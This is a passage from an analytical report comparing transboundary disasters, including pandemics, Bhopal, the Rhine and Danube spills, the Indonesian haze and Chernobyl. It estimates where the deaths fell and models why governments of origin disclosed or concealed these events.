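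The toll also depended on when the virus arrived. Influenza reached Western Samoa in 1918, when food was short and there was little medical help. Neighbouring American Samoa, which quarantined arriving ships, had no influenza until 1920 and then recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) also found low death rates in other places the virus reached late. Tasmania had its first cases in August 1919 and lost 0.08% of its people. The virus may have weakened by then, but the paper could not establish why later outbreaks were milder.

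The world total is too uncertain to calculate national shares with confidence. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* gives a 1920s estimate of 21.5 million deaths and a 2002 estimate of about 50 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. India's 14 million deaths would be 28% of the newer total but about 65% of the older one, an implausible share for a country with about a sixth of the world's people. India's share was large on either figure, and it had the heaviest loss of any country with usable records, though it had no part in starting the pandemic.

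### Wuhan and the countries that followed

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, in late 2019. China officially counted 3,869 deaths in the city's first wave, more than four fifths of the national total at the time, so within China the toll did follow the origin. Researchers later tested more than 9,000 Wuhan residents for antibodies and found that about 7% had been infected. Across the whole city, that would be about 770,000 infections, which with 3,869 deaths gives a fatality rate of 0.5%. That is plausible, though perhaps a little low for a new disease in overwhelmed hospitals.

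A few weeks later, New York City had a much higher death rate than Wuhan. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated about 24,000 excess deaths there between 11 March and 2 May 2020, or about 290 per 100,000 people. Wuhan's official rate was 35 per 100,000. Even if Wuhan's true rate was three times the official one, New York's was more than twice as high.

Comparing whole countries requires excess deaths, because governments tested for the virus and recorded deaths so differently. WHO's statisticians, in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in the world in 2020 and 2021, which is 2.74 times the number that governments reported. More than two thirds of them were in 2021. The country estimates that WHO published in 2022 include these, with rates calculated from population:

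| Country | Excess deaths, 2020–21 | Per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peru | 290,000 | about 870 |
| Russia | 1.1 million | about 740 |
| India | 4.7 million | about 340 |
| United States | 930,000 | about 280 |
| China | slightly below zero | about 0 |

China had slightly fewer deaths than expected over the two years, partly because its restrictions also suppressed other infections. The United States was far richer than Peru or India but still had a higher death rate than the world average of about 190 per 100,000. Ferguson's doubt about how well wealth would protect rich countries looks justified there.

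These figures vary widely in quality. Peru and the United States have reasonably complete death records. For India, WHO had only partial figures from some states and filled the gaps with a model. The Indian government rejected the result, which was about ten times its own count. Almost half the world's countries lack the data to track excess deaths directly. They aren't a random sample, so a model fitted to countries with good records may be inaccurate for them.

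*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* put excess deaths over the same two years at 18.2 million. It covered 191 countries and territories but had records of deaths from all causes for only 74. The two totals differ by more than 3 million, but both estimates include almost no excess deaths in China, so the uncertainty does not affect the comparison between China and the worst-hit countries.

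A COVID-19 death count that stops at the end of 2021 leaves out China's later wave of deaths. China lifted most of its restrictions in December 2022, and the virus then spread through nearly the whole country in a few weeks. A senior Chinese epidemiologist estimated in January 2023 that about 80% of the population had caught it. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the first five weeks, which excluded deaths at home.

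Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, estimated that China had 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December 2022 and January 2023, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Because they had no national death records, they counted obituaries of staff at three universities and used internet searches for funeral-related terms to extend the pattern to the rest of the country. University employees are not typical of China's population.

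China's central estimate is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, roughly half the American rate for 2020 and 2021 alone, but its total is twice the American total for those years. China may therefore be among the countries with the most deaths, though it had fewer per head than the United States, Russia or Peru. If 80% of the population had caught the virus, Xiao and colleagues' estimate implies a fatality rate of about 0.17%, a third of the rate implied for Wuhan. Vaccines and a milder variant had made each infection less dangerous, so China's three-year delay probably saved a great many lives, even though the restrictions did not keep the virus out for good.

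### What investigators know about the origin of COVID-19

In 2021, WHO set up an advisory group of 27 experts to investigate where the virus came from. The group published its report in June 2025, and WHO (2025) announced that all hypotheses remained open, including infection from an animal and escape from a laboratory. The experts lacked much of the information they needed. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that China had not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

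In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the 27 went further than the official position, writing that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The closest known relatives are bat viruses, one from China that shares 96.1% of the pandemic virus's genetic code and one from Laos that shares 96.8%, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026). A gap of 3 or 4% represents decades of separate evolution, so neither is the direct ancestor. Nobody has identified the animal that would have carried the virus to people.

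The American government takes the opposite side, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the true origin of COVID-19. The administration repeated the case in July 2026, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). By February 2026, WHO had not received the intelligence behind Washington's claims, which it had requested several months earlier, according to NDTV's *World Health Body Urges US To Share Covid Origins Intel*. Intelligence that nobody outside the government can examine should not count for much against published research, but that research is also incomplete because China has refused to release the early data.

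Unlike the argument over 1918, the argument over COVID-19 is mostly about how the pandemic began rather than where. China is the state of origin under either of the main hypotheses, because the market and the laboratory are both in Wuhan, though Chinese officials have suggested that frozen food brought the virus in from abroad. Which hypothesis is right matters more for blame, since laboratory research fits the International Law Commission's idea of a hazardous activity more easily than the sale of an infected animal does.

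### SARS in 2003

SARS began in southern China in November 2002 and spread through Hong Kong to about thirty countries and territories. WHO's final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths.

| Place | Cases | Deaths | Share of deaths | Deaths per million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | 45% | 0.3 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 39% | 44 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 6% | 1.4 |
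| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 4% | 8 |
| Everywhere else | 179 | 13 | 2% | close to 0 |

Mainland China and Hong Kong together had 84% of SARS deaths, so by total deaths SARS fell hardest on the state of origin. The result per person depends on where one draws the boundary. Hong Kong had by far the highest death rate, but mainland China's was lower than Canada's because the outbreak hit only a few provinces badly, while the rate is averaged over nearly 1.3 billion people.

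SARS killed nearly one in ten of its known patients and could spread quickly, but people were seldom infectious before they felt ill. They shed the most virus around the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. Health workers could therefore find most infectious people by looking for symptoms, then isolate them and watch their contacts. These measures pushed the reproduction number below 1 and broke the last known chain of transmission by July 2003. People with COVID-19 often infected others a day or two before they had symptoms, and some never had any, so the same methods missed many of them.

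Even with SARS, a country that was slow to recognise its first patient could have a serious outbreak of its own. In February 2003 a woman returned to Toronto from Hong Kong with the virus and died at home. Her son, whom she had infected, waited for hours in a crowded emergency department before anyone knew he had SARS, and most of Canada's cases trace back to that hospital.

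## Industrial accidents at Bhopal and elsewhere, and where their victims lived

Like fallout, a poisonous chemical does not multiply, and it thins out or breaks down as it travels. It does harm abroad only if it is still dangerous when it reaches a border, which depends on the distance, how long the chemical lasts and the direction of the wind or river. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, all of them in India. Two later accidents in Europe did much of their damage in other countries because the poison got into a river. In 2015, smoke from fires in Indonesia probably killed people there and in Malaysia and Singapore.

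### How far the gas travelled at Bhopal

The Bhopal plant made the pesticide Sevin from methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank, and the heat of the reaction boiled the liquid, which escaped as gas over a few hours. Estimates of the amount range from 27 tonnes, in *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters*, to 40 tonnes, in *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster*.

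Methyl isocyanate gas is about twice as dense as air, so the cloud stayed near the ground and drifted through streets and houses. The cool, fairly still night air slowed its dilution. There were too few local weather readings to map the cloud precisely, but McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure to an industrial disaster* that it reached about 7 km.

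A rough calculation shows why the gas was no danger to other countries. If 27 tonnes of it spread evenly through the lowest 10 metres of air over a circle 7 km in radius, each cubic metre would contain about 18 milligrams, more than 300 times the American workplace limit. The nearest foreign border is more than 600 km from Bhopal. If the gas spread to the same height over a circle of that radius, its concentration would be about a twentieth of the limit, even if none of it had broken down.

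The toll was so high because more than half a million people lived within reach of the gas. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the city had zoned the site for light industry and commerce, not for hazardous plants. The original approval covered only mixing pesticides from ready-made ingredients, including small quantities of methyl isocyanate from the American parent company. Under pressure from competitors, the Indian subsidiary later began to make the ingredients itself.

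### Counting the dead and injured

Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal run from 2,500 to 30,000, partly because they cover different periods. The government of Madhya Pradesh, Bhopal's state, attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, close to Broughton's figure of more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The upper figures add up to 30,000, the highest total that McCord and colleagues cite.

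The official figure is best read as a minimum because it includes only deaths that officials accepted as caused by the gas, and many families buried or cremated their dead before anyone had recorded them. Estimates of premature deaths in later decades are less reliable. They depend on knowing how many of the same people would have died anyway, and nobody set up a proper long-term programme to follow the survivors. Researchers also disagree about how many stayed. According to one account, a large share of the exposed population left for good when the plant restarted to use up the remaining methyl isocyanate, but a study that McCord and colleagues cite found that 91% remained in the area.

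The number of injured is just as uncertain. Some estimates put it at up to 200,000, but in 2006 the state government put it at 558,125. That is roughly everyone the gas reached, so it must include many people whose symptoms were mild or temporary. About half of the exposed women in their first three months of pregnancy miscarried, the stillbirth rate tripled, and twice as many newborns died.

### Men born in 1985

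McCord and colleagues looked for lasting damage in people who had been in the womb at the time of the leak. They used a household survey from 2015–16 for cancer and schooling, and an employment survey from 1999 for disability. They compared men born in 1985 with older and younger men, first within 100 km of the plant and then in the rest of Madhya Pradesh. The estimated effect is the difference between the two comparisons:

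effect = (1985 group − other ages, near Bhopal) − (1985 group − other ages, further away)

The subtraction removes anything that had always been different about the Bhopal area and anything that affected everyone in the state born in 1985. These comparisons leave out women because most Indian women move to their husband's home when they marry, so a woman's address in 2015 is weak evidence of where she was in 1984.

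By this method, the men born near Bhopal in 1985 were about eight times as likely as other men to report having cancer. They also had about two fewer years of schooling and were one percentage point more likely to be out of work because of a disability. The effect on disability was twice as large within 50 km of the plant, as one would expect if the gas had caused it.

The cancer result is weak. Only 17 of the 7,031 men surveyed reported having cancer, so the eightfold risk must rest on a few people. McCord and colleagues also ran a different statistical model, which they consider unsuitable for this design, and its uncertainty range extended from a tenth of the normal odds to more than 100 times the normal odds. The schooling effect disappeared when they looked only at people living much closer than 75 km, which is odd because those people should have suffered most.

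McCord and colleagues also chose the 100 km limit after seeing where the cancer rates and the ratio of boys to girls changed, which tends to make an effect look stronger than it is. In their birth data, boys made up 64% of births near Bhopal in the years before the leak and 60% in 1985, while the normal share is about 51%. The survey was probably missing many girls, which could explain the four-point drop.

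The evidence for lasting harm to people within a few kilometres of the Bhopal plant is strong, but the claim that the gas affected people 100 km away needs better data, such as a proper cancer registry that records places of birth. The nearest border is about 600 km from the plant, so even harm 100 km away would have fallen within India.

### Who controlled the plant, and what is left in the ground

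Union Carbide Corporation, the American parent, owned 50.9% of the Indian subsidiary that ran the Bhopal plant. India's government had insisted that local investors hold a significant share, and the government itself held 22%.

Whether Bhopal counts as transboundary harm depends on who controlled the plant. If the American headquarters made the decisions that led to the leak, all of the harm fell outside the country that exercised control. The disaster was domestic, at a company with a foreign shareholder, if Indian managers ran the plant and Indian authorities were responsible for supervising it. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and lawyers argued about it for years before and after the 1989 settlement. Bhopal supports the idea that disasters fall hardest on the state of origin only if India is the state of origin, and even then only because the gas never reached another country.

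The gas dispersed quickly, but chemical waste from the plant has contaminated the soil and groundwater around it for decades. In 2025 the authorities moved 337 tonnes of stored waste to Pithampur, an industrial town about 250 km away, and burned it there despite local protests. This did not clean up the contaminated ground in Bhopal, which is a much larger task.

### The Rhine after the Sandoz fire

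On 1 November 1986 a warehouse belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz burned down at Schweizerhalle, about 10 km upstream of where the Rhine leaves Switzerland. The warehouse held about 1,250 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals. According to *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (Giger 2009), the firefighters could have let the building burn out while protecting its neighbours. They chose to put the fire out fast because a warehouse next door contained phosgene, a highly poisonous gas. At least 10,000 cubic metres of water then ran off the site into the river, carrying about 30 tonnes of pesticides.

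A phosgene leak could have killed people in Basel and in the German and French towns beside it, so the firefighters' choice was reasonable. But their choice also shifted harm to people and fish far from the fire by sending the poison down the river.

In Switzerland, residents of Basel had to stay indoors for several hours while foul-smelling smoke from the fire at Schweizerhalle drifted over the city, and cleaning up the site took about six years. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Schweizerhalle* (2016) reports that nobody tried to alert people across the border in Germany and France. Some commuters learned of the fire from customs officers in gas masks, who told them to go home.

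Most of the damage to the Rhine was outside Switzerland. The chemicals killed nearly all the eels for 400 km, as far as the Loreley rock near Koblenz in Germany, and harmed insect larvae and worms in the Netherlands. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Admit Delay in Rhine Toxic Spill Alert* gave an estimate of 500,000 dead fish and eels. The river recovered faster than many people expected, and small animals had recolonised the riverbed within months. Giger thinks the damage would have been worse if decades of pollution had not already driven out the most sensitive species.

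Waterworks along the Rhine stopped taking water from the river for more than a week. Trucks brought drinking water to a German town of 25,000 people, and breweries in Düsseldorf stopped production, according to *The Rhine* (2016) from the ICPR, the commission through which the countries along the river protect it. Giger argues that the soil of the riverbanks would have filtered out the pesticides anyway, so the shutdowns were reaction harm. They were still a sensible precaution, because Sandoz kept correcting its list of the warehouse's contents.

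The neighbours were angry at first. On 12 November the environment ministers of France, West Germany and the Netherlands met the Swiss, who admitted that their warning had come late. According to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, the visitors pressed Switzerland to adopt safety rules like those of the European Community. Switzerland did so in 1991, and Sandoz paid the four countries 43 million Swiss francs in compensation, according to Swissinfo's *Chemical disaster still burns in Swiss memory*.

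In October 1987 the Rhine countries also agreed to halve their discharges of about 40 pollutants by 1995. They exceeded their targets and spent some €13 billion, mostly on sewage treatment. The fire had little to do with sewage, but it gave governments the public support to spend the money. Several countries drew drinking water from the Rhine, so they had a reason to keep cooperating after the anger had passed.

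### Cyanide from Baia Mare

A dam break at Baia Mare, in northwest Romania, on 30 January 2000 also did most of its harm abroad. The company Aurul was using cyanide to extract gold from old mining waste. Rain and melting snow overfilled its waste pond, and about 100,000 cubic metres of water containing 50 to 100 tonnes of cyanide poured into a tributary of the Danube. An international task force later described the weather as severe but not exceptional, according to edie's *Urgent action needed to prevent another Baia Mare disaster*. The cyanide reached Hungary within two days, Yugoslavia on 11 February and the Black Sea about four weeks after the spill.

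People downstream were in less danger than fish, which are about a thousand times more sensitive to cyanide. Hungary reported 1,240 tonnes of dead fish, Yugoslavia large amounts and Romania very little (UNEP/OCHA's *The Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare, Romania* (2019), the public summary of a joint United Nations mission). These were the governments' own reports. Hungary, which later claimed damages, had a reason to give a high figure, and Romania had a reason to give a low one. The cyanide measurements are also hard to reconcile. The highest reading was 7.8 milligrams per litre at Satu Mare in Romania but 32.6 at Csenger in Hungary, a short way downstream, where the concentration should have been no higher. The mission suggested that the two countries had sampled at different places and times, but it could not check because its team arrived three weeks after the cyanide had passed.

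Romania's low count also has an innocent explanation. The rivers around Baia Mare had been badly polluted for decades, and one was known as the "Dead River", so there were probably few fish left to kill. An accident can appear to do little harm in a country because earlier damage has left little to destroy.

The Baia Mare cyanide spill put people living near the Romanian plant in more danger than people in Hungary, though Hungary suffered the most damage to fisheries and wildlife. Cyanide in private wells in the Romanian village of Bozanta Mare reached nearly 80 times the legal limit, and the spill interrupted the water supply of 24 Romanian municipalities. The local environment agency took about ten hours to tell the water authority, which delayed the warning to residents. Hungary's public water came mostly from deep wells that the cyanide did not reach.

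The neighbours cooperated during the emergency. Hungary temporarily closed a dam to raise the water level and dilute the cyanide, Yugoslavia banned fishing and closed Belgrade's water intake, and all three governments asked for the United Nations mission. But in April 2001, after Aurul had refused to settle, Hungary sued the company in Budapest for about $102 million, according to RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001).

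Ownership also complicated blame in this case. Reuters' *Hungary claims $100 millon over cyanide river spill* (2001) reported that an Australian firm, Esmeralda Exploration, owned half of Aurul and the Romanian state owned 45%. Esmeralda had gone into liquidation, so Hungary was in effect suing a company whose main solvent owner was the Romanian state.

### Smoke from Indonesia in 2015

People in Indonesia start fires every year to clear land for farming and forestry. In 2015 the fires were unusually bad, and smoke covered much of Sumatra and Kalimantan, Indonesia's part of Borneo, for weeks and drifted over Malaysia and Singapore. *Public health impacts of the severe haze in Equatorial Asia* (Koplitz et al., 2016) estimated that the smoke caused 100,300 excess deaths. The study used satellite data and an atmospheric model to work out how much fine particle pollution people had breathed,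 then applied the link between fine particles and death rates from earlier research. *Harvard-Columbia study finds that 2015 haze in Indonesia likely caused 100,300 premature deaths* (Higonnet, 2016) gives the totals for each country, and the rates below use rounded 2015 populations.

| Country | Estimated deaths | Share | Deaths per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 91,600 | 91% | about 36 |
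| Malaysia | 6,500 | 6% | about 21 |
| Singapore | 2,200 | 2% | about 40 |

By total deaths, this is the clearest case of a disaster that crossed borders and still did most of its harm at home. The death rate was slightly higher in Singapore than in Indonesia, but that is because most Indonesians live on islands far from the fires. About 70 million people lived in Sumatra and Kalimantan, and even if only half of Indonesia's deaths were there, the rate on those islands would be about 65 per 100,000, well above Singapore's.

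Nobody counted these deaths, and the total is uncertain. Other researchers and Indonesian doctors welcomed the estimate as an advance (Wright 2016, *Study estimates 100,000 deaths from Indonesia haze*). The Malaysian authorities rejected it because they had found no increase in acute respiratory illness (AsiaNews 2016). This is not a strong objection, since fine dust also kills through heart disease and strokes.

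Singapore's death records are a bigger problem for the estimate. About 20,000 people a year died there at the time, so 2,200 extra deaths would have been a rise of more than a tenth, but only a few hundred more people died in 2015 than in 2014. Smoke can shorten lives without killing people at once, so some of the deaths could have come later, but the model may also predict too many. Later modelling put the total for 2015 at about 44,000, less than half the estimate by Koplitz and colleagues. But they counted only adults in only three countries, which would make their figure too low.

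Each country's share is more reliable than the total. If the model overstates the danger of smoke everywhere by the same factor, Indonesia's share stays at about 91%. That share would be wrong only if the model was wrong about where the smoke went, or if people in one country were much more vulnerable than people in another.

Singapore closed its schools for a day and used a 2014 law on smoke from abroad to demand information from Indonesian companies. Indonesia at first declined help from Singapore and Malaysia in fighting the fires, but later accepted it, and both countries sent aircraft.

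## How states of origin disclosed or hid a disaster

Governments can respond to a disaster abroad only once they know about it, and the government where it began is usually the first to know. Swiss and Romanian officials issued their warnings about the Rhine and the Danube hours late, mostly because of confusion. Governments elsewhere deliberately kept quiet, because news of an accident or an epidemic brings trade bans, cancelled trips and embarrassment.

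### The choice as a calculation

Suppose that reporting a disaster costs a government S in sanctions and lost trade, and brings help worth A. The net cost of reporting is S − A. If the government hides the disaster, outsiders find out with probability p. It then bears the same sanctions plus an extra penalty K for the concealment, and it gets no help. The expected cost of hiding is p × (S + K), so the government should report when

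S − A < p × (S + K)

or, rearranged, when p is greater than (S − A) / (S + K). The table shows how the threshold moves, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | S | A | K | Reports once p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| No help on offer | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| No penalty for hiding | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Neither help nor penalty | 10 | 0 | 0 | never reports |
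| Sanctions twice as heavy | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.72 |

If a government gets no help for reporting an outbreak and no penalty for hiding one, it never gains by reporting, because the worst it risks by hiding is the same sanctions it would face for reporting. Heavier sanctions protect importers from the current outbreak but make governments less willing to report future ones.

This is a simplification because it treats discovery as a single event, when the chance of discovery builds up over time. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of finding out each day, the chance that they know passes 0.53 on the eighth day. A government would therefore report at once if it were looking a month ahead, but not if it were looking only a week ahead.

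The calculation also leaves out harm at home, since a government that hides an epidemic may lose more of its own people to it. If that extra harm is H, the government should report when S − A is less than p × (S + K) + H. In the starting case, an H of 3 lowers the threshold for p from 0.53 to 0.33.

### Models of outbreak reporting

Harm at home is central to the model of Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. A country finds a small outbreak and decides whether to tell WHO. If it does, WHO sends medical help, which lowers the chance of a national epidemic, and trading partners impose sanctions. The country reports if

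S ≤ (q₀ − q₁) × y

where q₀ is the chance of an epidemic without help, q₁ is the chance with help, and y is what an epidemic would cost the country itself. Suppose that help cuts the chance from 30% to 10% and that sanctions cost 8. The country then reports only if an epidemic would cost it at least 40, since 0.2 × 40 = 8. Deaths in other countries don't enter into its decision at all.

The basic version leaves out the chance of being caught, p, and the penalty, K, so a country that hides an outbreak is never punished. Malani and Laxminarayan also assume that nobody would punish a country already in a full epidemic, which makes a large K unlikely. But they add that trading partners who fear an undetected outbreak may restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, as when Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries in 2005. If these pre-emptive sanctions cost the country 3, reporting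 adds only 5 to its losses, and it will report if an epidemic would cost it 25 or more. Unlike K, pre-emptive sanctions don't depend on catching the country, but they also hurt countries that have no outbreak.

Better diagnostic tests can make countries less willing to report outbreaks. An accurate test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners respond with heavier sanctions. They also relax their precautions against countries that report nothing. Malani and Laxminarayan present this reluctance to report as a possibility that depends on the size of these effects. In the published version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), they concluded that informal surveillance, such as news reports and rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure.

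The sanctions in these models are realistic. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers, although WHO had advised that barriers would not stop the disease. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) argues that governments used the barriers as political cover at home. This political use makes it hard to promise states a light response in return for honesty. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) attributes states' concealment of outbreaks to the lack of such a promise.

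Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* examined how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both unwillingness to report and inability to detect the disease contributed to delays. The two are hard to tell apart, because a government hiding an outbreak will usually claim that it was still investigating.

Outsiders often find out about a disaster quickly. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, a study of 322 reports from 2003 to 2009, compared WHO's announcements with those of ProMED-mail, an email service on which doctors and volunteers share news of outbreaks. ProMED-mail was ahead by about four days on average and by 54 days at most. The study covers only outbreaks that somebody eventually reported, so the chance that outsiders find out about any given outbreak must be lower than these figures suggest.

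### Chernobyl by the hour

Chernobyl is the best-documented test of the calculation. The times below are Moscow times, two hours ahead of Sweden.

| Moscow time | Time since the explosion | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 1986, about 01:23 | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 26 April, 05:00 | 4 hours | Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, hears of a fire but is told that the reactor is intact |
| Night of 26–27 April | about 24 hours | Moscow learns that the reactor is damaged and radioactivity is rising sharply |
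| 28 April, 09:30 | 56 hours | Detectors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, react to a worker's shoes |
| 28 April, 15:00 | 62 hours | Swedish scientists narrow the source to a few Soviet sites |
| 28 April, 21:00 | 68 hours | Soviet television announces the accident |
| 14 May | 18 days | Gorbachev speaks about it in public for the first time |
| 25–29 August | 4 months | Soviet experts explain the accident at a meeting in Vienna |
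| 1992 | 6 years | An international report blames the reactor's design more than its operators |

For most of the first day, the leaders in Moscow did not know what they had to disclose. Vorotnikov (1986), a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wrote in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* that the plant's director had reported that the reactor was apparently undamaged. Makukhin (1986), a deputy energy minister, wrote in *Urgent Report* that the fire was out, staff were cooling the core and health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Moscow received accurate information that night and decided on 27 April to evacuate the town.

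The leaders then said nothing to other countries for almost two days, while the cloud reached Lithuania and Sweden. Managers at Forsmark first suspected a leak of their own and sent about 800 staff away, Kyiv Post reports. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how scientists ruled that out and, less than six hours after the first alarm, narrowed the source to Chernobyl and four other Soviet sites. The mixture of radioactive substances on an air filter in Stockholm showed that a reactor somewhere had had an accident, and wind records showed that the air had come from Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics.

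When Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about an accident, they denied it. They still had not confirmed one that afternoon, according to Kyiv Post. The television announcement that evening was four or five sentences long. In the version preserved by RFE/RL, it said that one reactor "has been damaged" and that the injured were getting help, but it did not mention a release of radiation.

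Gorbachev himself wanted to make an announcement quickly. In *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), a translated record from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he tells the others, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Several of them agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to the United States, argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. The head of the KGB remarked that only a small circle of people knew.

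Dobrynin's remark is the argument from p, but he was wrong about which country had detected the accident. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the CIA learned of it on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. The record of the meeting gives no time of day, so we can't tell whether Sweden had already asked about the accident. If it had not, the Politburo decided to publish because it expected discovery, and officials kept denying the accident for some hours after their leaders had decided to admit it. If it had, the leaders were only confirming what Sweden had worked out. Either way, they had known for more than a day that the accident was serious, and foreign detection was the only argument about other countries that anyone at the meeting gave for announcing it quickly.

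### What Moscow kept back for six years

After 28 April 1986, Soviet officials could no longer hide the Chernobyl accident, but they could still hide details that foreigners could not measure. On 14 May Gorbachev put the toll at nine dead and 299 in hospital with radiation illness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings* (1986). He also called Western coverage "a mountain of lies" and claimed the government had released the facts as fast as it learned them. A secret record from two days earlier, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), lists 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness.

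Gorbachev's figure of 299 radiation sickness cases after Chernobyl was close to the 345 in the secret records, and both were higher than the 134 that doctors eventually confirmed. He left out about 9,800 other hospital patients. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied the secret records in 1991, suspects that officials emptied the hospitals by raising the permitted radiation dose tenfold on 8 May. That may partly explain the discharges, but many of the patients were probably under observation and never had radiation sickness.

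Soviet officials lied to their own people for longer than to foreigners about some matters, including one that Swedish radiation detectors would not have picked up. In August 1986, a secret instruction told meat plants to spread contaminated meat around the country as widely as possible and to mix it with ten times as much clean meat.

The cause of the accident stayed hidden longest. On 3 July 1986 the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo that RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, were "potentially dangerous" in their design and proposed that the country stop building them. At the Vienna meeting seven weeks later, the Soviet delegation mainly blamed the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time that the delegation also conceded some design faults, including the reactor's tendency to speed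 up when it lost cooling water. But the delegation did not tell the meeting that the control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up instead. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983.

A former Soviet nuclear official told *Nuclear Engineering International* that foreign specialists had run their own calculations and concluded that the Vienna account contained falsehoods. He had raised the matter with the head of the Soviet safety inspectorate in 1989. New Soviet studies followed, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted the emphasis from the operators' actions to the control rods and safety systems in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

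The calculation explains the long delay fairly well. The value of p was much lower for the design than for the explosion, because fallout carries evidence of an accident abroad and a faulty control rod stays inside the reactor. S was probably higher, because admitting the fault would have cast doubt on every other reactor of the type while the country depended on them for electricity. The Soviet Union bore almost none of K, since it broke up in December 1991, before INSAG-7 appeared.

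### Officials who hid facts from their own capital

The calculation treats a government as one person, but most disasters begin far from the capital, under somebody who will be blamed. For a plant director or a mayor, S is the loss of a job or a prison sentence, and p is the chance that the central government finds out. A central government that is willing to report an accident cannot do so if its own officials have hidden it.

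The local failures at Chernobyl involved concealment, disbelief and fear of acting alone. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who visited the plant for *Pravda*, the party newspaper, wrote to the leadership that the radiation in Pripyat had been evident within an hour, and complained that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. *Political Fallout* (2017) reports that the civil defence organisation urged that people be warned and moved promptly, but the party and the KGB resisted. The plant's director, who later went to prison for his part in the accident, may have believed that the reactor was intact, because the available instruments could not measure radiation that strong.

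Local concealment is still common. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described political and bureaucratic barriers to reporting below the national level, along with shortages of staff, money and laboratories. A penalty on the national government alone does little to change a local official's decision unless the government passes some of it on.

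### SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

SARS shows the harm that a longer delay in disclosure can do. Malani and Laxminarayan write that health authorities in Guangdong province reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to the national ministry in November 2002. China did not tell WHO until early February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people on his floor, who carried the disease to Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, but China did not let WHO's experts into Guangdong until early April. Ge (2024) attributes the refusal to fear of border restrictions.

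The provincial authorities had told the ministry, so local officials had not simply deceived Beijing. Chinese secrecy rules at the time treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. In Beijing, the military hospitals kept their patients out of the city's count. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told journalists that the official figure was false. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's official case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

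Malani and Laxminarayan believe that earlier reporting could have saved many hundreds of lives. Since 774 people died in all, that is plausible only if prompt reporting would have stopped the outbreak while it was still in Guangdong. It might have, since isolating patients worked everywhere else, but by late February doctors in Guangdong had been treating the disease for three months without stopping it. An early warning would more certainly have helped Hong Kong and Toronto, where hospitals did not know what disease they were treating.

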